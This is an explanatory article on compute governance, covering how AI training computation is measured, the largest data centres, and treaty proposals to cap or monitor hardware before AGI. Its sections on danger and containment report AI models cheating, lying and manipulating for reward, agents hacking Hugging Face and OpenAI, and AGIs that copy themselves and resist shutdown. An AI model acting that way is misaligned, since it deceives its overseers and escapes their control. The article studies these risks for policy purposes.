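# Restricting powerful computers before artificial general intelligence exists

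## Computing power and how it is measured

Some researchers and campaigners want governments to restrict the world's most powerful computers in order to delay or prevent artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Some proposals would ban training any model with more than a set amount of computation. Others would limit how fast a computer may be or how long it may run, require large data centres to be registered and inspected, or require restrictions inside the chips. Nearly all the proposals are based on the assumptions that building AGI takes an enormous amount of computing power and that outsiders can find, count and control the machines that supply it. Specialists use "compute" to mean either computing power or the amount of calculation done with it, and they call the wider field compute governance.

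### Models, training runs and chips

A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, together with a fixed recipe for combining them with an input to produce an output. Developers set the weights through a training run rather than by hand. For a language model, the computer compares the model's prediction of the next word in a text with the actual next word, adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction, and repeats this over an enormous body of text. This phase is called pre-training and makes up the bulk of the training. Developers then add further rounds, called post-training, to make the model more useful, for instance by rewarding good answers.

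Inference means running a finished model, as when a chatbot answers a question. One answer takes a tiny fraction of the computing power used to train the model. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that most AI computing power still goes to inference, because so many people use the models. Training and inference run on much the same hardware, so a building full of AI chips is not in itself evidence that anyone is training a model there.

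The arithmetic behind AI is mostly multiplication and addition, repeated on a huge scale, and much of it can be done at the same time. An AI chip is a processor built to do this. The best-known is Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022 at about $34,000; Google and Amazon design their own. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that keeps public databases on AI hardware, compares the power draw of one such chip, around 1,000 watts, to that of a microwave oven running nonstop in its primer *What you need to know about AI chips*.

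A single H100 chip working at 40 percent of its rated speed would need about 20,000 years to complete the largest training run on public record, so developers split the job over tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. In ordinary large-scale training, the chips combine their results after every step rather than only at the end, because each step changes the weights that the next step starts from. Leading models are also too big for one chip's memory, so even a single step involves passing data between several chips. Slow connections leave expensive hardware idle, so developers put the chips in one building or campus and join them with very fast links. A set of chips networked closely enough to work on one task is called a cluster.

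### Amounts and speeds

"Computing power" can mean an amount or a speed, and a rule that caps one does not cap the other. The unit for an amount is the FLOP (floating-point operation), which is one arithmetic operation on real numbers as a computer stores them. The unit for a speed is FLOP/s, or operations per second. Many writers use "FLOPs" for the amount and "FLOPS" for the speed, and the two are easy to confuse.

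Pumps filling a reservoir make a fair comparison. The water in the reservoir, in litres, corresponds to FLOP, and the flow from the pumps, in litres per minute, corresponds to FLOP/s. A few weak pumps will fill the same reservoir as many strong ones if they run for long enough. The relation for computers has the same form:

computation = number of chips × speed per chip × share of that speed actually used × time

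or, in symbols,

*C* = *N* × *s* × *u* × *t*

with *C* in FLOP, *s* in FLOP/s, *u* a fraction between 0 and 1, and *t* in seconds. The fraction *u* always falls short of 1, since chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another, and some of them break down.

GPT-4, the model OpenAI released in 2023, gives a worked case. Leaked data suggest that OpenAI trained it on around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* Nvidia rates the A100 at 312 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit number format usual at the time. Take 95 days, or 8.2 million seconds, and suppose that the chips averaged a third of their rated speed:

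25,000 × (3.12 × 10^14) × 0.33 × (8.2 × 10^6) ≈ 2 × 10^25 FLOP

where 10^25 is a 1 followed by 25 zeros. An inspector with access to the building could count the chips, look up their speed and time the run. The soft number is *u*. Only someone with the operator's records can know it well, and an error of a factor of two there carries straight through to the answer.

A chip performs more operations per second when the numbers are less precise, and halving the precision roughly doubles the speed. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, and the chip does about half that on 16-bit numbers. A cap in FLOP/s is therefore ambiguous by a factor of two or more unless it specifies the number format. This loophole is unlikely to grow much, because common formats have already shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and Epoch AI sees little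 or no room to go lower.

Analysts compare different chips by converting them to H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak 8-bit speed by that of the H100, so a million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast, count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. This measures theoretical speed, and real performance can differ.

### How large the largest are

The largest known training run is that of Grok 4, which Elon Musk's AI company released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that it used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, some 25 times the figure for GPT-4 above. Such estimates exist only for models about which enough is public, and the true record by December 2026 is very probably higher. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* finds that the computation used in leading training runs has grown fivefold a year since 2020, which would put the biggest runs of late 2026 well above 10^27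 FLOP. However, a newer and better model does not always require a bigger run. OpenAI used less training computation for GPT-5 than for its predecessor GPT-4.5 because, according to Epoch AI, it chose to expand post-training, where extra computation was bringing better returns.

Hardware for runs above 10^27 FLOP certainly exists. Josh You, a researcher at the institute, told Transformer that a run of that size would take at least 200,000 chips. In late November 2026 the five largest known AI data centres, by Epoch AI's estimates, were these:

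| Data centre | Owner | H100-equivalents | Power for computing equipment (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | 1,475,000 | 1,246 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 1,019,000 | 824 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 818,000 | 1,037 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 770,000 | 676 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 769,000 | 636 |

The New Carlisle data center draws a quarter more power than Abilene but has a fifth less computing capacity, so a site's power is only a rough guide to its computing capacity. The power figures are also estimates, based on satellite images, permits and company statements. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, about 80 percent of them should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

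The table counts neighbouring buildings, usually less than 10 km apart, as one data centre whether or not they share a network, so a data centre may not be a single cluster. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* records that SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding-tool maker Cursor were all using Colossus 2 in August 2026. The 1.475 million is best read as an upper limit on the size of the largest known single-site cluster, and nobody outside the companies knows how close any one job has come to it.

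These sizes quickly become outdated. Cottier (2026) calculates in *Largest AI Data Center* that the record for a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Fairwater Atlanta held the record in December 2025 and now ranks fifth. Lee (2025) estimates in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that it could then have done 23 training runs the size of GPT-4's every month.

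Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 16 million were running, by Epoch AI's best guess. The computing power sold per quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that growth held through 2026, the total sold would be near 50 million by the end of the year. This extrapolation is believable because shipments of Google's chips through its supplier Broadcom came to 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The largest site in the world holds about 3 percent of that estimated total. A rule that covered only the few largest machines would leave most of the world's AI computing unaffected, which supporters can present as an advantage and critics as a gap.

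### What makes computing power governable

A government that wanted to slow AI could try to control data, algorithms, researchers or hardware. Sastry and colleagues, nineteen authors from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes, argue that hardware is a much better target than the others because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because its supply chain is concentrated. They argue mainly that controlling hardware is feasible. They do not call for a ban on AGI, and they say they disagree about which measures, if any, would be desirable.

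Computing hardware is detectable because it is large, gives off a lot of heat and uses a lot of power. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, a leading cluster of 20,000 H100s drew over 25 megawatts before cooling. Colossus 2 draws about fifty times that, and a site that size needs cooling plant and a power supply that are hard to hide from a satellite. Detection has therefore become easier for the largest sites, but not for smaller ones. Epoch AI notes that sites below about 100 megawatts are harder to find, and a cluster like the one behind GPT-4 would need perhaps 20 megawatts. Sastry and colleagues add that an operator could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant, that developers may learn to spread training over many sites, and that finding a building does not reveal what runs inside it.

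Chips are excludable, meaning that whoever holds one can keep others from using it, by unplugging it if necessary. Anyone who wants AI chips must own or rent them, and two users can't use the same capacity at the same time. By contrast, anyone can copy a better algorithm for almost nothing once it is online, and the US government failed when it tried to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s. A finished model's weights are just as easy to copy after a leak or public release, and running one copy takes far less hardware than training did, perhaps a few dozen chips by the 2024 paper's estimate. Control over large clusters is therefore most effective before a model exists.

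Ownership of the chips is also concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that 72 percent of the computing power sold by chipmakers since 2022 has ended up in the United States, against about 10 percent in China. This concentration makes restrictions easier to enforce, but it may not reassure people who live elsewhere.

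Computing power is easier to quantify than talent or ideas, which have no unit of measurement, because chips can be counted and have published speeds. This is true for an inspector who is let in, but outside estimates are less certain, and most of the 90 percent confidence intervals in Epoch AI's sales figures span a factor of about two. A more basic limit is that FLOP count the operations performed, which is only an indirect measure of ability. Better algorithms reach the same ability with less computation, and Sastry and colleagues themselves call training computation only a high-level proxy for what a model can do.

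The supply chain begins with design, which takes a year or longer for a leading chip, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Nvidia's chips made up over 66 percent of the AI computing power in use at the end of 2025, followed by those of Google, Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei. Most designers own no factory that could make their chips, so they send the plans to TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes nearly all of the world's supply on thin discs of silicon, mostly in Taiwan. TSMC depends on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which etch features smaller than a virus and are made only by ASML in the Netherlands. The most expensive part of a finished chip is its high-bandwidth memory, a fast type of memory that comes mostly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Epoch AI thinks this memory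 was perhaps the tightest limit on production in late 2025.

China is the main exception. US export controls restricted Huawei's access to TSMC, so the company builds its Ascend chips through a separate supply chain. Ascend chips made up roughly 6 percent of AI chips in 2025. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead over Huawei in usable high-bandwidth memory to narrow from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, but Nvidia's lead in computing power per unit of memory to widen from nearly threefold to ninefold over the same period.

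Whoever controls these few companies controls only the supply of new chips. That supply matters because, at the recent rate of growth, more than half of the computing power in existence at the end of a year was made during that year. But AI chips last several years, so every data centre in the table above would keep running if TSMC stopped production completely tomorrow.

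## The argument for restricting computers before AGI exists

Because a few companies make and own most AI chips, governments could probably restrict the largest computers if they chose to. Whether they should, and why they should do it before anyone has built an AGI, is a separate question. The supporters' reasoning comes down to five premises:

1. An AGI that nobody can control would be catastrophic, and no reliable means of control exists yet.
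2. Building the first AGI takes large and unusual computers.
3. Governments can find and restrict those computers.
4. Restricting an AGI after someone has built it is far harder.
5. The time gained is worth the cost.

Most of the urgency comes from the fourth premise. If governments could contain a dangerous AGI as easily as they could prevent one, they would do better to wait and see whether AGI turned out to be dangerous.

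### Origins of the proposal

Berglas (2008) made an early version of this argument in *Artificial Intelligence Will Kill Our Grandchildren (Singularity)*, before modern AI chips existed, and proposed making it illegal to build faster computer chips. Berglas reasoned that once the field came close to AGI, a small team of clever programmers anywhere in the world could finish one, whereas making chips takes large investments, big teams and extremely precise machinery. The proposal was modeled on the control of nuclear fuel. Anyone with enough plutonium can build a bomb fairly easily, but plutonium is very hard to make, so governments control it.

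Berglas also feared that existing computers might already be powerful enough to run an AGI. A desktop of the time could recognise speech almost as well as a person, and speech takes up at least a ten-thousandth of the human brain, so a machine 10,000 times faster than a desktop ought to match the whole brain. By that crude estimate, a single H100 is already more than ten times faster than necessary. Berglas therefore wanted, ideally, to destroy existing processors and return to machines about as powerful as the desktops of 1990. The plan was so drastic because it covered any computer that could *run* an AGI, whereas later proposals cover the computers that could *train* one and can leave desktops alone.

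*Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) considered hardware restriction among many other responses. Society could do nothing, integrate AGIs into its laws and economy, regulate research, enhance human abilities so that people keep up, or give up the technology. Developers could confine an AGI, use other AGIs to police it, or try to build in safe motives. The survey classed hardware restriction as a way of giving up the technology and dismissed all such proposals as not viable, because no society had ever permanently renounced such a general-purpose technology. Sotala and Yampolskiy preferred regulation and, in the long term, AGIs that learn human values. According to a footnote, which gives no reason, Berglas no longer thought that anyone could effectively restrict hardware or otherwise prevent AGI.

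Part of that verdict is now out of date. When Sotala and Yampolskiy wrote the survey in 2014, they cited writers who thought that AGI would need much less infrastructure than a nuclear weapon, but the largest AI data centre now draws more than a gigawatt. Many supporters today also want a delay, perhaps a very long one, rather than a permanent renunciation. But the lack of a precedent is as much of a problem for them as it was for supporters in 2014.

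The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky brought the idea to a mass audience in an article for TIME in March 2023. An open letter had just asked laboratories for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and Yudkowsky declined to sign it because it asked for too little. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. All large clusters would shut down, and governments would track every AI chip sold. He also wanted a ceiling on training computation that would fall as training methods improved, which implies that no fixed limit would last. He wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear retaliation. He later added that this did not mean using nuclear weapons first, and that he did not expect anyone to adopt the plan.

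The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, has since proposed a version that asks for less at the start. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) want governments to build an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to halt AI development, before deciding whether to use it. Barnett and Scher favour an eventual halt, but argue that people who doubt the danger should want the option too.

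### Danger and control

The argument that an uncontrolled AGI would be catastrophic does not assume malice, because gaining resources and avoiding being switched off help with almost any goal. Sotala and Yampolskiy conclude that many kinds of AGI would tend to copy themselves, break into other machines and take resources without regard for anyone's safety. Barnett and Scher add that researchers cannot inspect the goals a model develops in training, and that learning to shape those goals may take decades.

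Paul Christiano, who co-invented a training method that made ChatGPT possible and was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, says in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. He thinks the chance of an AI takeover is roughly even if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked the software platform Hugging Face and OpenAI itself, according to WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026). Christiano thinks the attack unfolded almost as a takeover attempt would, except that the agents did not come to see people as obstacles or try to seize full control.

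A critic can fairly answer that those are very large exceptions. Developers are finding these faults in systems still too weak to do lasting damage, and they may be able to correct them model by model, as engineers did with aircraft. Sotala and Yampolskiy accept that AGIs become easier to control the more time people have to adapt to them. Yudkowsky replies that this method stops working at the first system smarter than its makers, because a serious failure there would leave nobody to learn from it. Much of this disagreement is about whether AI will go from roughly human ability to far beyond it in months or over decades. But the premise requires only a substantial chance of disaster if no dependable remedy exists, and Christiano thinks none of the proposed fixes can yet be counted on.

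### Large computers that governments can find

Today's leading models are trained on enormous clusters, but better algorithms may make it possible to build the first AGI without one. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) cites estimates that better algorithms cut the computation needed by threefold to sixtyfold a year, and accepts that restrictions on computers would fail if a single consumer chip ever became enough. Supporters reply that governments could lower the limit on computing power as algorithms improve, and restrict the research that improves them. Barnett thinks that any restraint lasting more than a few months would need some limits on research. The premise therefore depends on how long large computers remain necessary, and on whether governments can restrict research as well as computers.

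Finding the computers is similarly difficult. Barnett points out that the absolute amount of hardware outside the large, known data centres matters more than the share. One percent of an estimated 50 million H100-equivalents worldwide is 500,000, so a regime that tracked 99 percent could still miss enough for a run larger than any on public record. Supporters can answer that half a million chips scattered among thousands of owners are not a cluster, and that anyone who gathered them in one place would need a power supply that is hard to hide. The open questions are how small a hidden cluster could be and still matter, and whether inspectors would find one that size.

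### Preventing a model and containing one

Barnett gives the fullest account of why restriction should come before AGI. Training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but running it takes only roughly 50. A stock of 50 million H100-equivalents could therefore form at most 500 clusters of 100,000 chips, or a million clusters of 50. Inspectors could plausibly monitor 500 sites, but no inspectorate that has ever existed could monitor a million server rooms.

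Copying makes containment even harder. The weights of the largest openly released models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Ordinary training also leaves many copies, because developers spread instances of the weights over different machines and save snapshots throughout the run. If a government orders a company to delete a dangerous model and the company obeys, a rival government still cannot know that nobody kept a copy. Tamper-proof logs would not prove deletion, since an attacker might recover the weights from physical traces such as a chip's power consumption, and the developer, which has the machines, could do so more easily than anyone. Barnett calls the verifiable deletion of a model an unsolved problem.

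This difference affects what a regime would have to do. Under the regime Barnett describes, governments would ban training above a threshold and move large clusters into monitored sites, but people could go on using existing models. Once a dangerous model existed, inspectors would have to check inference as well, even on small clusters. They would need either to detect forbidden work or to verify that chips run only approved models. These checks would affect everyone who uses AI, whereas a ban on the largest training runs directly affects a handful of companies.

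Some models might defeat even a regime of that kind. A model that could do AI research would find better algorithms itself, so limits on human researchers would no longer hold back progress. A model that could copy itself to new servers and resist shutdown would be even harder to remove. Barnett cites a study by the research organisation RAND that examines last resorts against such a system. These include setting off electromagnetic pulses at high altitude to disable electronics on the ground, and trying to shut down the global internet. Either would do immense damage and might still fail, partly because some data centres are shielded against such pulses.

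However, a trained model has not necessarily spread beyond its developer's control. If the weights exist only on one company's guarded servers, the company can stop running the model within hours, whether or not its rivals believe that it has deleted every copy. Good security might therefore provide much of the protection of a training ban at far lower cost.

Supporters reply that no company has security that good. Christiano, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), sees a good chance that a very powerful system held back for safety reasons would leak or be stolen. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, think that China could probably steal the recipe for training an advanced model, and maybe the weights. Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated clusters and has dealt with more than 18,000 internal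 vulnerabilities, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). That is real progress, but a company with so many weaknesses to fix could hardly have guaranteed that a model would not leak or be stolen. The owner would also be tempted to use the model, because a model powerful enough to be dangerous would also be valuable.

The contrast between thousands of chips and a few is also less decisive because a few chips can run only a small number of copies at once. Christiano warns of billions of AI agents, which would need very large data centres. Many models also perform best when they compute for longer on each problem. Barnett grants that if dangerous performance takes a great deal of such computation, it may be feasible only on large clusters that inspectors already monitor. How much easier prevention is than containment therefore depends on the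 harm. A few stolen copies might be enough to help someone design a biological weapon, but probably not to overpower a government.

Barnett also concedes that nobody can say in advance where the point of no return lies. No one knows how many untracked chips would be too many, and no one can know what a model will be able to do until its developer has trained it. Barnett concludes from this uncertainty that governments should act early. Sceptics can reply that a warning without an observable trigger would have justified a ban in 2023 as easily as in 2026.

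### What the extra time is worth

Berglas claimed only that limiting hardware "just gives us more time." Barnett and Scher describe the halt they favour as difficult to implement, slow to deliver the benefits of AI and not a complete strategy. They rate the risks of lost control, misuse and war under a halt as low, and the risk of a harmful and lasting political order as medium. These ratings are their judgement and not measurements. They also accept that a government could abuse an Off Switch for authoritarian ends.

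Delay could also make the arrival of AGI more abrupt. If chips keep improving and accumulating while software does not advance, the first AGI may find enough cheap hardware to run thousands or millions of copies of itself at once. Sotala and Yampolskiy call this a hardware overhang, and they report an argument for developing AGI early, while computers are weak enough to keep progress gradual. A ban on large training runs that left chip factories working would create such an overhang. Berglas's moratorium would avoid the problem because it stops the chips themselves. Barnett's regime would let the stock of chips grow but keep new ones in monitored data centres, where governments could decide how many a new system received.

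Most of the value of a delay depends on what people do with it. When Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slower pace in September 2026, he said care was worth the time "so long as we use the time we gain well", according to WYSO. Two months later Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. UA.News reports that dozens of its engineers have moved from expanding the models' abilities to safety and security work, and that more than 100 other employees will follow. Six weeks is very short compared with the decades that Barnett and Scher think the research may need.

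### What "before AGI" means in late 2026

The most cited forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, a small research group, and have changed considerably. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, described AI automating its own development in 2027. In December 2025 the group moved its date for superintelligence (AI that far surpasses the best humans at almost all intellectual tasks) to 2034, as The Independent reported in *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds', expert warns*. The neuroscientist Gary Marcus had dismissed the original scenario as science fiction.

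Then the forecast dates moved earlier again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead in April 2026, described a milestone at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, moved his median date for it from late 2029 to mid-2028. The dates moved only slightly earlier in August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, by Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead.

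In November METR, an independent evaluator, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI has sped up progress there by a factor of 1.7. In August, even their most aggressive model put the chance of that happening by November at less than 4 percent. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down, meaning that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team in the world without AI. They see a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Mowshowitz is a little more cautious in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), putting the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. He would be surprised but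 not shocked if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028.

"Before AGI" can mean before any one of these milestones. In his 2023 essay *Close the Gates*, Anthony Aguirre draws the line at neural networks that outperform nearly everyone at a wide range of intellectual tasks. Barnett draws it earlier, at any model that could substantially help to build a catastrophically harmful one. A model that was good enough at AI research would cross that line even if it could do nothing else.

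METR's estimate makes that line hard to apply, because nobody has yet put a number on "substantially". Barnett, writing in August, assumed that existing models were safe to keep running. But if speeding up a leading laboratory by a factor of 1.7 counts as substantial help, some existing models may already have crossed the line, and it would be too late to prevent them. If the line is the replacement of human researchers, there may be a year or two left.

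Either reading leaves little time for diplomacy. Barnett and Scher thought an Off Switch would probably take months or more to build, even if world leaders wanted one immediately. Sotala and Yampolskiy relayed the worry that arms-control negotiations would take considerably longer than the last steps to AGI. UA.News reports that OpenAI's leaders have proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. These limits would take effect only after AGI exists, when inspectors might already have to check inference as well as training.

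## What the main proposals would ban, cap or monitor

Proposals for governments to restrict computers before AGI exists can sound alike but differ greatly in what they would leave legal.

### Four kinds of restriction

Monitoring without a limit requires companies to report what they do but doesn't restrict it. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) mentions a 2023 US executive order, since rescinded, that required developers to register models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Monitoring alone doesn't delay anything, but nearly every stricter scheme includes it because a government can't enforce a limit on training runs it doesn't know about.

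A cap on each training run bans any run that uses more than a set amount of computation. It does not limit the number of runs or how much computing power a company can have. A company with a million chips could keep them all, use them to run existing models for its customers, and train a hundred permitted models side by side.

A cap on operating speed limits how many floating-point operations a computer can perform per second (FLOP/s). Regulators could apply it to a cluster, so that a forbidden training run would take impractically long, or to a finished AI system, so that it could not think much faster than the people supervising it. A speed cap does not by itself limit total computation, since a slow computer can run for longer.

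Removing the hardware means switching chips off for good, destroying them or closing the factories that make them. Berglas proposed a measure of this kind in 2008. Removal is the hardest rule to evade but also the least selective, because the chips that could train a dangerous model also run harmless ones. Most of the recent proposals would use it only against a country that cheats on the agreement or leaves it.

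"Compute cap" can mean a limit on one training run, on the speed of one system, or on the world's total stock of chips. The three leading schemes combine these limits in different ways.

### Aguirre's double cap

The physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes capping training at 10^27 FLOP and running a finished system at 10^20 FLOP/s. The training cap was above every known run when he published it in March 2025. Grok 4, released four months later, used about half that much compute, and the largest runs of late 2026 probably exceed the cap.

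The speed cap is the combined output of about 100,000 H100s running at full speed on 16-bit numbers, or half as many on 8-bit numbers. It applies to each AI system, meaning a set of connected models and other software, not to a whole data centre. Colossus 2, the largest known data centre, could legally run about fifteen systems at the cap simultaneously, as long as they were separate. An inspector would have to decide whether systems that exchange messages count as one.

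Aguirre's total for a model's training computation includes fine-tuning, preparing its data and, if a larger model was used to help train it, training that larger model. If the larger model's training weren't counted, a company could get around the cap by training a small model on a big one's answers. The total excludes trial models that people looked at and discarded.

The United States would act first. It would ask every company that is based there, does business there or uses chips made there to stop any run that might exceed the cap. Within about a year it would require companies to register runs above 10^25 FLOP. Any fast-linked cluster capable of 10^18 FLOP/s, or about 1,000 H100s, would need regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep computing. Security features in the chips, like those that lock a stolen phone, would enforce this. The US would also warn other countries that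 it might lift its pause if they did not take similar steps.

The US, China and any other country with advanced chip factories would then negotiate an agreement and set up an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The agency could lower the caps as algorithms improve, or raise them if that became safe. Aguirre suggests that evidence such as a mathematical proof of safety would justify raising them.

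These caps are meant to prevent a runaway advance to superintelligence. Aguirre relies more on legal liability to deter AGI itself. Anyone who built or ran a system that was at once highly autonomous, general and capable would be liable for all the harm it did, even without negligence, and executives could be personally liable for gross negligence. Developers could avoid this strict liability by, among other things, staying at or below a tenth of the caps. A company worried about lawsuits might therefore treat 10^26 FLOP as its training limit.

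### The MIRI agreement

MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is far stricter. It provides a treaty text of fifteen articles, with a commentary on each, and would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. That is a thousandth of Aguirre's cap and a twentieth of the computation used to train GPT-4. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody knows how much computation it takes to produce a dangerous model, and because algorithms would probably improve before the agreement took effect.

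Under the draft, runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need advance approval. The developer would have to show officials all the code and data, use only techniques on an approved list, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would need no permission. Officials could also exempt safe projects, such as medical or self-driving systems, and let some of them exceed 10^24 FLOP under supervision. Officials would count the raw operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so a developer would gain nothing by switching to less precise numbers.

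Existing models would stay in use. Scher and colleagues counted 50 to 100 models above the limit in mid-2025, and since anyone can download many of them, no government could withdraw them all. Developers could continue to train an old model only up to 10^23 FLOP, and any new general model would have to be small. The agreement would thus roughly freeze AI at the level it had reached.

Each country would have 120 days to place every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, in a declared site open to inspectors. This would limit the speed of unmonitored clusters, because 16 H100s would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. Owners would keep their chips, though some with small clusters would have to move them into a larger data centre and use them remotely. Factories could keep making AI chips if inspectors tracked each one to its destination, and officials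 could limit annual production to prevent stockpiling. Owners would have to switch off any chips whose use inspectors could not determine.

The agreement would also restrict four areas of research:

- better training methods for general-purpose AI
- distributed training, which could escape inspection
- advances in making AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient ones

Officials would ban some of this research and supervise the rest. The ban would also cover funding, teaching and publishing the prohibited research. Governments would check compliance by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and placing auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, few enough to make such checks conceivable. They also call restricting research "normally a bad idea" and say they are not excited about it.

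The United States and China would run the agreement through a council on which each had a veto. A technical body would work out the details, and its head could tighten a threshold immediately in an emergency, but only for thirty days unless both countries approved. MIRI's other version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, written to accompany a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, has the same thresholds but a council of fifteen members. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council hold seats, other countries elect ten more, and most decisions need only a majority. The United States and China could therefore be outvoted on limits to their own AI industries, so they seem more likely to sign the version that gives each of them a veto. Under that version, however, either country could block a lower threshold when a better algorithm had made one urgent.

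Members could use sanctions, then sabotage and, as a last resort, military force against a country or group that tried to build superintelligence anyway. The agreement has no end date. A country could leave with twelve months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. Scher and colleagues suggest that members might lift the restrictions once researchers had a multi-year record of solving AI safety problems and experts agreed that their methods would work on superintelligence. They would also want strong controls on misuse and a cautious AI project under global supervision. None of these conditions can be measured the way FLOP can, so members deciding whether to end the halt would be arguing over matters of judgement.

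The draft concentrates on training and lets people run existing models, because in August 2025 those models did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence. METR's findings at Anthropic have since weakened that assumption, so a government that signed the agreement today would probably need to control some uses of existing models as well.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends slowing AI development and monitoring it more closely instead of freezing it. In its year-by-year scenario, Plan A, the US and China make a deal that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, summarises the terms in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips, find nearly all existing chips, and move them into licensed data centres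 that each side could audit. Companies such as Anthropic and DeepSeek would continue training models in those centres.

Plan A mainly limits what models can do, rather than setting a fixed computing threshold such as 10^24 FLOP. Both countries would raise this limit at the same time and by the same amount, until AI was about as capable as the best human experts in the mid-2030s. They would then pause and use those systems, still confined to guarded data centres, to work out how to make a superintelligence safe. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, this pause could last indefinitely if the problem remained unsolved. Computing power would grow throughout, but governments would issue tradable permits for it so that no economy could more than double in a year.

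Each country, rather than a global body, would regulate its own companies while the others checked, and developers would have to publish how they train their models. If the deal collapsed, the US and China would destroy the data centres built since it began, so that neither could restart the race with ten or a hundred times as much hardware as before. Each might hold a kill switch for the other's new data centres. Alternatively, the US could build in Mongolia and China could build in Canada, so that each could destroy the other's data centres without attacking its home territory.

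A ceiling on ability is closer to what people fear than a ceiling on FLOP. Scher and colleagues say they would have preferred one, but they chose to limit computation because nobody can know a model's abilities in advance. Plan A would therefore depend on testing models during and after training, and on models not hiding what they can do. It is also unclear who would decide when to raise the ceiling. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A has no real decision procedures and so describes only half of a deal. The MIRI draft is much more specific on this point, though it requires two rivals to agree on everything.

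### Why Plan A does not stop completely

The scenario also describes an alternative, Plan S, in which the world shuts down AI development and tries to gain more than 25 years. The main reason for preferring Plan A is that treaties don't last. Astral Codex Ten cites the START treaties on American and Russian nuclear weapons, which held for a few decades before Russia's war in Ukraine ended cooperation and the last one expired in 2026. If a halt was likely to collapse after twenty or thirty years, it would be better to use that time to build AI carefully than to resume the race later under worse conditions.

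Secret projects are another worry, because each side would probably manage to hide a small share of its chips and, given enough years, might produce something dangerous with them. Under Plan A, the open projects would stay far ahead of any hidden one, but a full stop would leave it with no competition, so even a modest secret cluster could be very valuable to the government that owned it. Chips and algorithms would also keep improving until a dangerous model needed only a university's computers. Alexander adds his own concern that a long delay leaves people exposed to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers that advanced AI might help prevent.

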